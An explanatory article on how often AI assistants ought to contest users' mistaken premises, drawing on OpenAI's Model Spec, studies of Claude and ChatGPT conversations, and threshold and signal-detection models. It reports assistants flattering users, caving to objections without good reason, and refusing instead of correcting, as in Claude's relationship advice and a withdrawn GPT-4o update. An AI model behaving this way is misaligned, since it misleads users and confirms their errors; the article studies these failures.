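# What rate of disagreement should an AI assistant show its users

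## What it means for an assistant to disagree with a user

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are language models trained to answer people's requests in conversation. People bring them plans, drafts and beliefs about the law or their own health, and some of what they bring is mistaken. An assistant that never contradicts its users confirms their mistakes, but if it contradicts them by habit, it wastes their time and they stop listening to it. An assistant's rate of disagreement can be expressed as the share of conversations in which it tells the user that something is wrong. Whether a given rate is right depends in part on what counts as disagreement.

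Suppose a woman in the United States is about to open a bakery as a sole proprietor. She asks an assistant for a cash-flow forecast and mentions that she won't owe income tax on the first year's profit because she will leave it in the business account. She is wrong. A sole proprietor and her business are one taxpayer for income tax, so she owes tax on the profit whether or not she takes the money out. But she has not asked about tax, and the assistant could write the forecast without mentioning her mistake. It has at least six ways to reply.

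| Reply | In the bakery case | Does it contest her belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Commends the tax saving and enters zero for tax | No |
| Omit | Builds the forecast without a tax line and without comment | No |
| Ask | Asks where she learned that the profit would be tax-free | Only if the question tells her that there is a doubt |
| Qualify | Builds the forecast and adds that she may owe tax on the profit after all | Yes |
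| Correct | Tells her that she will owe the tax, explains why and adds a line for it | Yes |
| Refuse | Declines to prepare financial forecasts | No |

Her belief about tax is a *premise*, meaning a claim, assumption, plan or self-assessment that a user states or takes for granted in a message. An assistant *contests* a premise when it tells the user that the premise is wrong, doubtful or incomplete. Disagreement here means contesting a premise, and the *disagreement rate* is the share of messages or conversations in which an assistant does so.

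This definition excludes refusals and suggested alternatives, though both can look like disagreement. A refusal turns down the request without addressing the belief behind it. If the assistant declines to make the forecast, the baker keeps her mistaken belief, whereas an assistant that corrects her will usually also do everything she asked. Suggesting an alternative can leave the belief uncorrected too. If the assistant suggests that she hire an accountant, she might decide against the expense and remain mistaken.

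Tone is also separate from disagreement. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. OpenAI marks one warm, admiring reply as a violation because it never mentions the syllables, and approves an equally warm reply that does.

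The baker's premise arrives in her first message, before the assistant has answered. Suppose the assistant corrects her, and she replies that her brother-in-law has run a shop for years and has never paid tax on what he left in the account. Her reply is an *objection*, a user's challenge to an answer the assistant has already given. An objection may contain real information (perhaps the brother-in-law owns a corporation, and she now means to set one up) or only insistence. *Caving* is abandoning a correct answer after an objection that gives no good reason to do so. A model could be good at spotting wrong premises and still cave, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the other.

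### Opposite errors

An assistant can mishandle a premise by letting a wrong one stand, which is a *missed correction*, or by contesting a sound one, which is an *unwarranted contradiction*. Researchers mostly use "sycophancy" to mean agreement or praise that the evidence does not support, given because the user seems to hold the view or want the praise. It produces missed corrections. Contrarianism, a raised tendency to contest premises whether or not they are wrong, produces unwarranted contradictions. In both cases, the reply depends too little on whether the user is right.

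The disagreement rate therefore cannot by itself show that an assistant is behaving well. Suppose twenty of a hundred messages rest on a wrong premise, so the *base rate of wrong premises* is 20%. One assistant contests exactly those twenty. Another contests twenty messages at random, so on average it catches four of the wrong premises, misses sixteen and contradicts sixteen people who were right. Both have a disagreement rate of 20%, but they differ in *discrimination*, which is how well an assistant tells wrong premises from sound ones. How readily an assistant contests premises depends separately on its *threshold*, the probability of error above which it contests a premise. Lowering the threshold makes an assistant contest more often without making it better at telling which premises are wrong.

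Agreeing with a user is not sycophantic in itself either. If the baker had written that she would owe tax on the profit she left in the account, the assistant should have said yes. Agreement is sycophantic when it depends on what the user appears to believe, and a single transcript seldom shows whether it does. A tester can check this by keeping the question the same, changing the user's apparent belief and seeing whether the answer changes. OpenAI's rule for objective questions includes much the same test, saying that the factual content of a reply should not vary with the phrasing of the question. The assistant may acknowledge the user's stance or sympathise with it, but should not change its own just to agree.

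An assistant can also be sycophantic while contradicting the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user shows the assistant a definition of the US electoral college and remarks that it seems kind of bad. OpenAI faults one reply, which vaguely agrees with the user, for not being constructive. It labels another reply sycophantic, although that reply disagrees with the user by calling the definition great and in need of no change. The label is a little puzzling unless the user wrote the definition and wants reassurance, which is unclear from the message. Still, it fits the idea that unearned praise is a fault even when it contradicts the user.

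### Whether "sycophancy" is the right word

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers use the word "sycophancy". In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, they sort the methods for measuring it into five groups. Some researchers give the user a persona, such as a 38-year-old doctoral candidate in computer science, and check whether the model's answers shift to suit it. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, plant misleading terms in a query, pair an image with a false statement about it, or have a second language model judge the replies. None of the reviewed studies measured how people perceive the replies, and the only one with human raters asked them about the model's overall performance. Since a sycophant, in ordinary English, is someone trying to win favour, Batzner and colleagues advise researchers who have not measured human perception to write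 "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead.

This criticism is partly right. Persona tests can mistake personalisation for sycophancy, because a computer scientist and a beginner may reasonably want different explanations of the same facts. The demand for human perception is harder to accept. Researchers can establish from the answers alone whether a stated belief changes the facts in them, and a person who has just been flattered may not be the best judge of flattery.

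In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to calling language models sycophantic. The Greek *sykophántēs* was an informer or malicious accuser, and the sense of flatterer came much later. Germani and Spitale argue that, through all its changes of meaning, the word has described someone acting for a purpose, whereas a language model has no interests to advance. They prefer "complacent", meaning that a model tends not to question what users tell it because its training data, reward signals and design favour agreement. On their account, developers can still be sycophantic, for instance by keeping a model agreeable so that customers return. They fear that calling models sycophantic leads people to blame and try to fix the model's supposed character instead of the incentives its makers set up.

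The point about incentives is good, and it holds whichever word one uses. "Complacent" fits the assistant that silently builds the baker's forecast. It fits less well when an assistant praises a poor haiku or drops a correct answer when challenged, because the model then says something new and false instead of leaving an error alone. Germani and Spitale also propose ways to measure complacency, including how often a model accepts false premises and how often it volunteers a correction when a prompt contains an error. Both would be useful, but they cover only prompts with errors, so a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. A measure of excessive agreement should therefore be paired with a measure of excessive contradiction.

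### How developers train an assistant

An assistant's readiness to contest a premise is learned in training, which runs in stages. In *pre-training*, the developer trains a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including one in which a friend assures a shopkeeper that she owes no tax, but it has no consistent way of answering people. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer gives it one by training it to imitate example responses, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued with more questions.

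A model can learn from examples of good responses, but these are slow to write, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. So developers collect *preference data*, human judgements of which of two or more responses is better. They use these to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score responses according to how the human judges would rate them. They then train the assistant with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant moves towards whatever the judges tended to prefer.

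In the baker's case, a judge compares a forecast that warns of a tax bill with a cheerful one that does not. A judge who knows the rule will probably prefer the warning, but one who shares her mistake, or simply likes the pleasanter answer, will train the reward model slightly in the wrong direction. Users can act as judges too, not just paid raters. OpenAI has said that it teaches its models to apply the principles in the Model Spec partly by using signals from users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The written rules and the ratings therefore shape the same model, and they can favor different answers.

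### What developers' published rules ask for

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth as a lie of omission. An assistant that recognised the baker's mistake and kept quiet would break this rule even if every number in its forecast were defensible. The Model Spec also prohibits white lies told to spare someone's feelings. Its section on sycophancy says the assistant should act as a firm sounding board when users want a critique of their work, and elsewhere it says the assistant should not be afraid to disagree respectfully. The rules against lying and sycophancy are defaults that a user or developer can switch off with an explicit instruction, but the assistant should not infer from hints that someone wants them off.

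OpenAI gives guidance on both of the gentler replies, asking and qualifying. Before asking a question, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of the question. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and add a note in case they meant another Rochester. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask a question first, since a generic card would be of little use. The assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. An assistant that knows the tax rule should therefore correct the baker outright, and say "you may owe tax" only when it is unsure.

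In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says it made the change because models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept the default of approaching questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume the user wants this based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

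The new text also says more about where disagreement should stop. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it allows the model to raise overlooked consequences, such as that a user may regret sending an angry email. The model should not treat its forecast of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. In one new example, described in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order straight away and flatly refusing are both violations. The approved reply asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. OpenAI also warns the model against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

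Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The cake example has that weakness, at least for anyone interested in disagreement, because the user's own earlier request gives the assistant a reason to speak up. The baker has given it no such permission. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's approach of principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

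Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests for measuring how well they follow it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

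OpenAI's rules on candour, sycophancy, questions and hedging set conditions rather than a frequency. Under them, an assistant should speak up if a missing fact is material, ask if a wrong guess would cause more trouble than asking, and hedge if the doubt should change what the user does. How often it does each will depend on who its users are. The same assistant, following the same rules correctly, would contest many premises about tax from people opening their first business and very few from accountants.

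## How often users are wrong and how often assistants say so

Measuring how often users are wrong requires someone to read their messages and mark the mistaken ones, which researchers have mostly done with questions. A question's *presupposition* is what it takes for granted. "How is current stored in power plants?" has a false presupposition, because power plants do not store current. False presuppositions are one kind of wrong premise, and probably the easiest to count, since the mistake is in the same sentence as the question.

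### Wrong premises in real questions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) give the newest estimate from chatbot conversations, about 13%, in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They randomly sampled 500 messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. One of them went through the sample until a hundred questions were labelled, and two other people then each labelled a different half of the hundred as a check.

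The sample is only a hundred questions, so if thirteen of them had false presuppositions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%. The labels are also uncertain. The first and second readings differed on fifteen questions, more than the number finally counted as false. They agreed on 85%, compared with the 77% expected from two people who each marked 13% of the questions at random.

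The way Wang and colleagues chose questions probably lowered their estimate. The first reader discarded any message that required specialist knowledge to label, and lay people are most likely to be mistaken about specialist subjects. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law. Their sample also leaves out most requests and remarks, because it includes only messages that end with a question mark. The baker who mentioned her tax-free profit while asking for a forecast would have been left out unless her message ended with one.

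Earlier studies of naturally occurring questions found higher rates. Wang and colleagues cite 21% from a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, and 25% from CREPE, a dataset that Yu and colleagues built from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Chance could explain the gap between 13% and 21%, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 13% and 25%. The CREPE figure may be higher because people go to the forum when something puzzles them, and false beliefs often cause puzzlement. For example, someone who thinks that power plants store current is likely to wonder how. Someone who asks a chatbot how to sort a list in Python is making far fewer assumptions that could be wrong.

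A narrower definition gives a far lower rate, even in the same collection. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, estimated that only one WildChat conversation in 500 relates to misinformation. They looked for claims that were false, widely circulated and potentially harmful if they spread further, such as the claim that people need to avoid radiation from 5G masts. They spent over 180 hours inspecting more than 26,000 conversations, selected by keyword search from WildChat and a similar collection, to obtain 309 usable queries. They had first tried filtering with GPT-4, but it identified the right conversations with less than 3% accuracy.

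One in 500 is 0.2%, so the 13% estimate is about 65 times as high. The two estimates need not conflict, because most mistakes are not misinformation. Someone can get the date of a battle wrong, or misremember what a landlord said, without repeating a rumour. The broader count is more relevant to a disagreement rate, although it treats a harmless slip the same as a dangerous belief about medication.

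WildChat's users are also an unusual sample. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that the dataset's creators thought most users probably worked in or around IT. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. The study also found that one can rarely tell from a prompt what the user believes. Someone who asks a question with an absurd presupposition may be confused or may be testing the chatbot. Guo and colleagues found role-play and attempts to get around a model's safety rules among their misinformed queries, so counting every false premise would include some that the user didn't believe.

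These estimates suggest that very roughly a tenth to a quarter of the questions people ask about general subjects contain false presuppositions. They do not give a rate for a tax or medical assistant, whose developer would have to sample that assistant's users. Benchmarks cannot supply the rate either, because their designers add false presuppositions on purpose. Half of the questions in one cancer benchmark's test set contain them, as do all of the questions in some synthetic benchmarks.

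### How often Claude resists or reframes what users want

Published measurements of assistants' behaviour count things that only partly overlap with disagreement. The most detailed is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how Claude responds to the values users express, such as efficiency, authenticity or, occasionally, rule-breaking. The study began with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, nearly all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Another copy of Claude then read each conversation and gave Claude's response one of seven labels.

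| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations | Share of those in which the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | – |

Huang and colleagues report all the percentages in the middle column except the last, which is the remainder. They are shares of all the subjective conversations, including the third or so in which the user expressed no values and Claude had nothing to support or resist. The right-hand column is recalculated without those conversations. Claude's rate of resistance ranges from 5% to 19%, depending on the denominator and on whether reframing counts as resistance.

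The measured share of conversations in which users expressed values depends on the wording of the prompt. It was 64.3% with the labelling prompt, which included values that a user "strongly implies", and 45.1% with a separate prompt limited to values that users stated outright.

The strong resistance is mostly refusal rather than disagreement. The label covers any conversation in which Claude refused a request, and it appeared disproportionately where users wanted hacking techniques or other harmful material. Reframing comes closer to disputing a premise, but Claude can reframe a concern without telling the user they are mistaken. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where Claude accepted the user's concern and offered another way of looking at it.

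The subjectivity filter also removed many of the conversations in which a user could be plainly wrong. Huang and colleagues wanted to study values, so they excluded exchanges that rested mainly on verifiable facts. Their prompt gives "Create a financial report" as an example of a mostly objective task, so the filter would probably have removed the baker's forecast, which contained a mistake that anyone could check against the tax rules.

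Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers 131,484 conversations in which people had come for emotional or psychological reasons, 2.9% of an initial sample of about 4.5 million from April 2025. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations. Some of this was disagreement as defined here, such as challenging a user's harsh view of themselves, but much of it was refusal, such as declining to give dangerous weight-loss advice or make a medical diagnosis.

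According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), a small Claude model measured pushback by reading each conversation and answering a single yes-or-no question: whether Claude had pushed back against, or refused to comply with, anything the user requested or said. Three people checked the method on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and their answers matched the model's 89.8% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence when pushback is uncommon. If the people had found pushback in one conversation in ten, a model that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 90% of the time. The shared conversations may well have contained more pushback than that, which would make the agreement stronger evidence.

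The best-known count for ChatGPT comes from The Washington Post, which reported in November 2025 on 47,000 conversations that users had shared. ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" about ten times as often as with "no". But the opening word is a poor guide to whether a reply agrees with the user. "Yes" is the right answer to many questions, "Yes, but you will owe tax on it" can correct a user's mistake, and "No, you're right to be angry" is agreement. People also chose which conversations to share, and they may have shared the ones they enjoyed.

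### Sycophancy in requests for guidance

Anthropic measured unearned agreement directly in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published in April 2026. It sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April and kept one set per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to deal with a partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether Claude, in each of these conversations, was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

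The grader labeled 9% of the conversations sycophantic, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In many of the relationship cases, Claude agreed that somebody else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, and the rate across all other subjects works out to about 7%. Anthropic therefore chose relationship advice as the focus for retraining later models.

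The figure for spirituality, 38%, is the highest and the hardest to interpret. If a user says a run of coincidences is a sign that he should move to Lisbon and Claude responds with enthusiasm, a grader can object to the enthusiasm but has no fact to check it against. Some of the 38% may therefore reflect how the grader thinks an assistant should talk about faith.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected to something it had said, and in 9% of the rest. (Anthropic calls these objections "pushback", the word it used in 2025 for resistance by Claude.) Anthropic thinks this is because Claude gives way under pressure, and suggests that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for it to stay neutral once a user has given one side of a story and then objected.

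Subject matter explains little of the nine-point gap. Users objected in 21% of relationship conversations, where Claude is most sycophantic, and in 15% on average elsewhere, but on the published figures that difference would account for less than one percentage point. The grading criteria may explain more. One criterion is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, which it can fail only if a user challenges it, so a conversation with an objection has one more way to be graded sycophantic. Sycophancy may also cause objections, since a user may object because Claude has already agreed carelessly about something they cared about. The doubling is good evidence that objections and sycophancy occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

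Subtracting the 9% from 100% does not give a disagreement rate, because the remaining 91% includes conversations in which Claude corrected someone, others in which it agreed with a sensible plan, and presumably some in which it contradicted a sensible plan without good reason. None of the published criteria penalises that last error.

### What the figures leave out

Researchers found false presuppositions in 13% of questions and pushback from Claude in fewer than 10% of coaching conversations, but these figures don't show that Claude lets mistakes through. The first covers questions that a largely technical group of users asked ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The second covers whole conversations with Claude about people's lives a year or more later, and it includes refusals. Nobody has measured how often people in coaching conversations are wrong.

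An assistant that corrected every false premise and nothing else would have a much higher disagreement rate per conversation than per question. Suppose each question has a 13% chance of resting on a false presupposition, independently of the others. Someone who asks five questions then has a 50% chance of being wrong at least once. Real mistakes cluster, because a person confused about tax will ask several confused questions about it, so the true figure for a conversation is probably lower than 50%, though still much higher than the figure for a single question.

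The Claude studies are also hard to compare with one another, because they classify the same reply differently. If a woman asks for help telling her sister never to call again, and Claude replies that a single missed birthday may not mean what she thinks it does, the first study would probably count this as reframing, while the second would count it as pushback. In the third, the reply only makes the conversation less likely to be among the 9% rated sycophantic. If Claude had instead declined to diagnose the sister with a personality disorder, the first study would have counted strong resistance and the second pushback, although Claude had contested nothing. Claude also changed between February 2025 and April 2026, so a difference between studies could come from the model, the users or the question put to the grader.

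Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. The remedy is to let Claude answer that there is nothing to report. The 2025 question about pushback avoids this problem by allowing a "no", and the labels for values include one for conversations without any values.

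Asking the grader a better question would still not show whether Claude was right to disagree, because that depends on whether the user's premise was wrong, and the grader in these studies sees only the conversation. It might recognise a mistake about tax, but neither it nor a human reader could find out from the conversation whether somebody's partner is manipulative. At most, it can judge whether Claude sounded more certain than a one-sided account justified, which is roughly what Anthropic's guidance study set out to do.

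Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the questions themselves. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions about health, science and general knowledge that contained presuppositions they knew to be true or false. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false ones. If they did equally well on questions like those in WildChat, they would correctly challenge a presupposition in about 8% to 10% of all questions and miss a false one in another 3% to 5%. Constructed questions may be easier or harder than the ones people really ask, however. The 8% to 10% range is similar to the figure for coaching conversations, but it counts only justified corrections, while the coaching figure also includes unjustified corrections and refusals.

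Outside researchers have recently gained some access to real conversations, under an arrangement Anthropic describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic has also released the aggregate results. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic team chose what to measure in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, including four kinds of friction between Claude and its users. To protect privacy, outside teams in the programme receive only totals and summaries, so they cannot check who was right in a conversation where Claude contradicted someone.

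WildChat's full conversations are public. Most of the replies come from models that are now several generations old, but researchers could put the same questions to a current assistant. Specialists could first label the premises of those questions as right or wrong, including the medical and legal ones that Wang and colleagues had to discard, and then count how often the assistant disputes wrong premises and how often it disputes right ones.

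## How the right rate follows from errors and their costs

Counting how often an assistant contests wrong premises, and how often it contests sound ones, yields two proportions. Let *H* be the share of wrong premises that it contests and *F* the share of sound premises that it contests. If *p* is the base rate of wrong premises, the disagreement rate *R* is

*R* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Here *pH* is the rate of warranted corrections and (1 − *p*)*F* is the rate of unwarranted contradictions. A perfect assistant contests every wrong premise and no sound one, so *H* = 1, *F* = 0 and *R* = *p*. But a rate equal to *p* does not show that an assistant is good, since one that contests premises at random can have the same rate.

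### Two assistants with the same rate

Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 messages, and 100 of those messages rest on a wrong premise. That rate is near the low end of the estimates for general questions.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong premises contested (*H*) | 80% | 35% |
| Share of sound premises contested (*F*) | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong premises contested, of 100 | 80 | 35 |
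| Sound premises contested, of 900 | 45 | 90 |
| Disagreement rate (*R*) | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of disagreements that are warranted | 64% | 28% |
| Chance that the user is wrong when the assistant does not contest | 2.3% | 7.4% |

Assistants A and B disagree equally often, so the number of disagreements doesn't distinguish them. But when assistant A disagrees, it is usually right, and when assistant B disagrees, the user would do better to ignore it. Each assistant also leaves 875 messages uncontested, either by agreeing or by saying nothing. Of these, 20 contain a mistake in assistant A's case and 65 in assistant B's.

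In general, the chance that an uncontested premise is wrong is *p*(1 − *H*)/(1 − *R*). For an assistant that always agrees, *H*, *F* and *R* are all zero and the formula gives *p*, so a user who had a 10% chance of being wrong before she asked still has a 10% chance afterwards. An assistant is equally uninformative whenever *H* equals *F*, which happens if it contests premises at random or contests all of them.

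Constant agreement does harm when the user treats it as evidence. Suppose a user believes she is using assistant A, but her assistant agrees with everybody. After it agrees with her once, she puts her chance of being wrong at 2.3%. If it agrees again and she treats this as new evidence, she puts it at 0.5%. The true figure is still 10%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) derives a similar result for a user who is trying to discover a pattern. The assistant offers examples that fit her hypothesis, she treats them as a fair sample of the world, and she grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a chatbot whose only aim is to validate whatever the user last said can mislead even an ideal reasoner who believes it is impartial.

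The two assistants' rates no longer match once the base rate changes. The formula can be rearranged as *R* = *F* + *p*(*H* − *F*), so each extra percentage point of wrong premises adds 0.75 points to assistant A's rate but only 0.25 to assistant B's. Among accountants, perhaps 2% of premises are wrong, so assistant A would contest 6.5% of premises and assistant B 10.5%. Among people opening their first business, with 30% of premises wrong, assistant A would contest 27.5% and assistant B 17.5%.

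*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a model trained to argue with itself. The model answers a question, produces an opposing answer and then gives a verdict. How often it produces opposition doesn't show whether the challenge is real or staged, so the test is whether its verdicts track the base rate when that rate changes. The verdict favoured the opposition 41.8% of the time on the training questions, against a true rate of 39.5%, and 62.0% of the time on a separate set, against 60.4%. A version trained without verdicts was off by 24 and 17 percentage points. Matching two base rates is much better evidence of real challenge than matching one, but a model could also do it by detecting that one set was harder and favouring the opposition more often across that whole set.

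### When a premise is doubtful enough to contest

An assistant seldom knows whether a premise is wrong. At best it has a probability, *q*, and must decide whether that is high enough to speak up. Let *B* be the benefit of correcting a wrong premise, compared with letting it stand, and *C* the cost of contesting a sound one, compared with leaving it alone. Contesting gains *B* with probability *q* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *q*. On average it is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, when

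*q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the rule to find the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient when no further test is available. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same fraction. They add that doctors have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds often look implausible compared with the ones doctors act on.

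Suppose a user asks for a medication timetable and gives a dose that looks ten times too high. If correcting a real mistake would do nineteen times as much good as a needless warning would do harm, the assistant should speak up whenever it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 1/20, or 5%, even if the user is very probably right. Another user wants help with wedding invitations and remarks that burgundy lettering will look elegant. This may be purely a matter of taste. Even if there is a real problem, such as burgundy being hard to read on black card, pointing it out does little good, and an unrequested opinion on someone's wedding is irritating. If the irritation would do three times as much harm as the correction would do good, the threshold rises to 75%. Doctors' thresholds vary about as widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which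 a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy, which doctors want to be nearly certain is needed.

*B* is easy to overestimate. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives illustrative costs of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for one detected and treated, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. Treated patients still suffer some harm, so the benefit of intervening is 80 rather than 95, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. An assistant's corrections are imperfect too, if only because users can ignore them.

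*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) formalizes this. In its model, the expected loss depends on how likely the user is to accept the advice, and every contradiction, right or wrong, adds a loss α for the effort of reconciling two opinions. If the user has two options, choosing the wrong one means a loss of *L*, and she follows the assistant's contradiction with probability *a*, then *B* is *aL* − α and *C* is *aL* + α. The threshold is therefore 1/2 + α/(2*aL*), which is always above 50%, compared with 5% for the drug dose.

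The two results differ because the contradictions lead the user to do different things. A user who cuts a correct dose to a tenth on the assistant's advice may be harmed as much as one who takes ten times too much. If the assistant instead asks the user to check the label before the next dose, the user loses a minute. The gentler wording lowers *C* a great deal and *B* only a little, so an assistant can say "please check this" even when it is so unsure that saying "this is wrong" would be reckless.

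A full account of *C* would include any loss of trust in later advice. However, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no significant link between how often an AI disagreed with experts and how readily they accepted its advice afterwards.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for tests. They derived two thresholds: the doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. An assistant's nearest equivalent to a test is a question. Let *k* be the burden of asking a question, and suppose the answer always settles the matter. Asking is then better than staying silent when *q* is above *k*/*B*, and better than contesting outright when *q* is below 1 − *k*/*C*. Suppose *C* is 1 and *k* is 0.2. For the drug dose, *B* is 19, so the assistant should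 ask whenever the probability of a mistake is between about 1% and 80%. For the invitations, *B* is one third, so it should ask only between 60% and 80%.

Real questions don't always show whether the user is wrong. Asking the baker how she has set up her business would probably reveal whether she owes the tax, but asking where she heard that the profit was tax-free might not. Still, a good question keeps the assistant from disputing some premises that turn out to be true, so an assistant that asks first may disagree less often and correct more mistakes.

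### Discrimination and readiness to contest

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how observers pick out a signal from noise, separately measures how well an assistant tells wrong premises from correct ones and how readily it contests premises. The theory assumes that each premise produces some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the assistant contests the premise when this evidence passes a cut-off. Wrong premises produce more evidence on average, but the distributions for wrong and correct premises overlap. Discrimination, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The *response criterion*, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

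*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A positive *c* means the assistant leans towards keeping quiet. Both formulas assume normal distributions with equal spread.

Assistant A has a *d*′ of 2.49 and a *c* of 0.40, and assistant B has a *d*′ of 0.90 and a *c* of 0.83. With a 10% base rate, assistant A's cut-off corresponds to a 23% chance that the premise is wrong and assistant B's to 19%, so they speak up at nearly the same degree of doubt. Assistant B's *c* is about twice as high, but that doesn't make it twice as reluctant, because *c* is a position on the scale of evidence and the threshold in the previous rule is a probability. Assistant B's lower *d*′ means that it is worse at telling wrong premises from correct ones.

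These quantities determine the best disagreement rate for a given assistant. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pB*), divided by *d*′, and this criterion determines *H*, *F* and *R*. In every case in the table, 10% of premises are wrong.

| Threshold, *C*/(*B* + *C*) | Best rate for assistant A (*d*′ = 2.49) | Best rate for assistant B (*d*′ = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for the drug dose | 25% | 68% |
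| 50%, both errors equally costly | 8% | 0.4% |
| 75%, as for the invitations | 5% | Under 0.01% |

A perfect assistant would contest 10% in every row. The worse an assistant is at telling right doses from wrong ones, the further its best rate is from 10%, because it has to query almost everything or almost nothing. The 68% is not practical advice, because the calculation holds *C* fixed, and people who had two in three doses queried would soon stop reading the queries.

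Discrimination and criterion also vary separately in real models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a described situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Within a family of models, the larger ones generally discriminated better. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. On another test, of when to call a software tool, two models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

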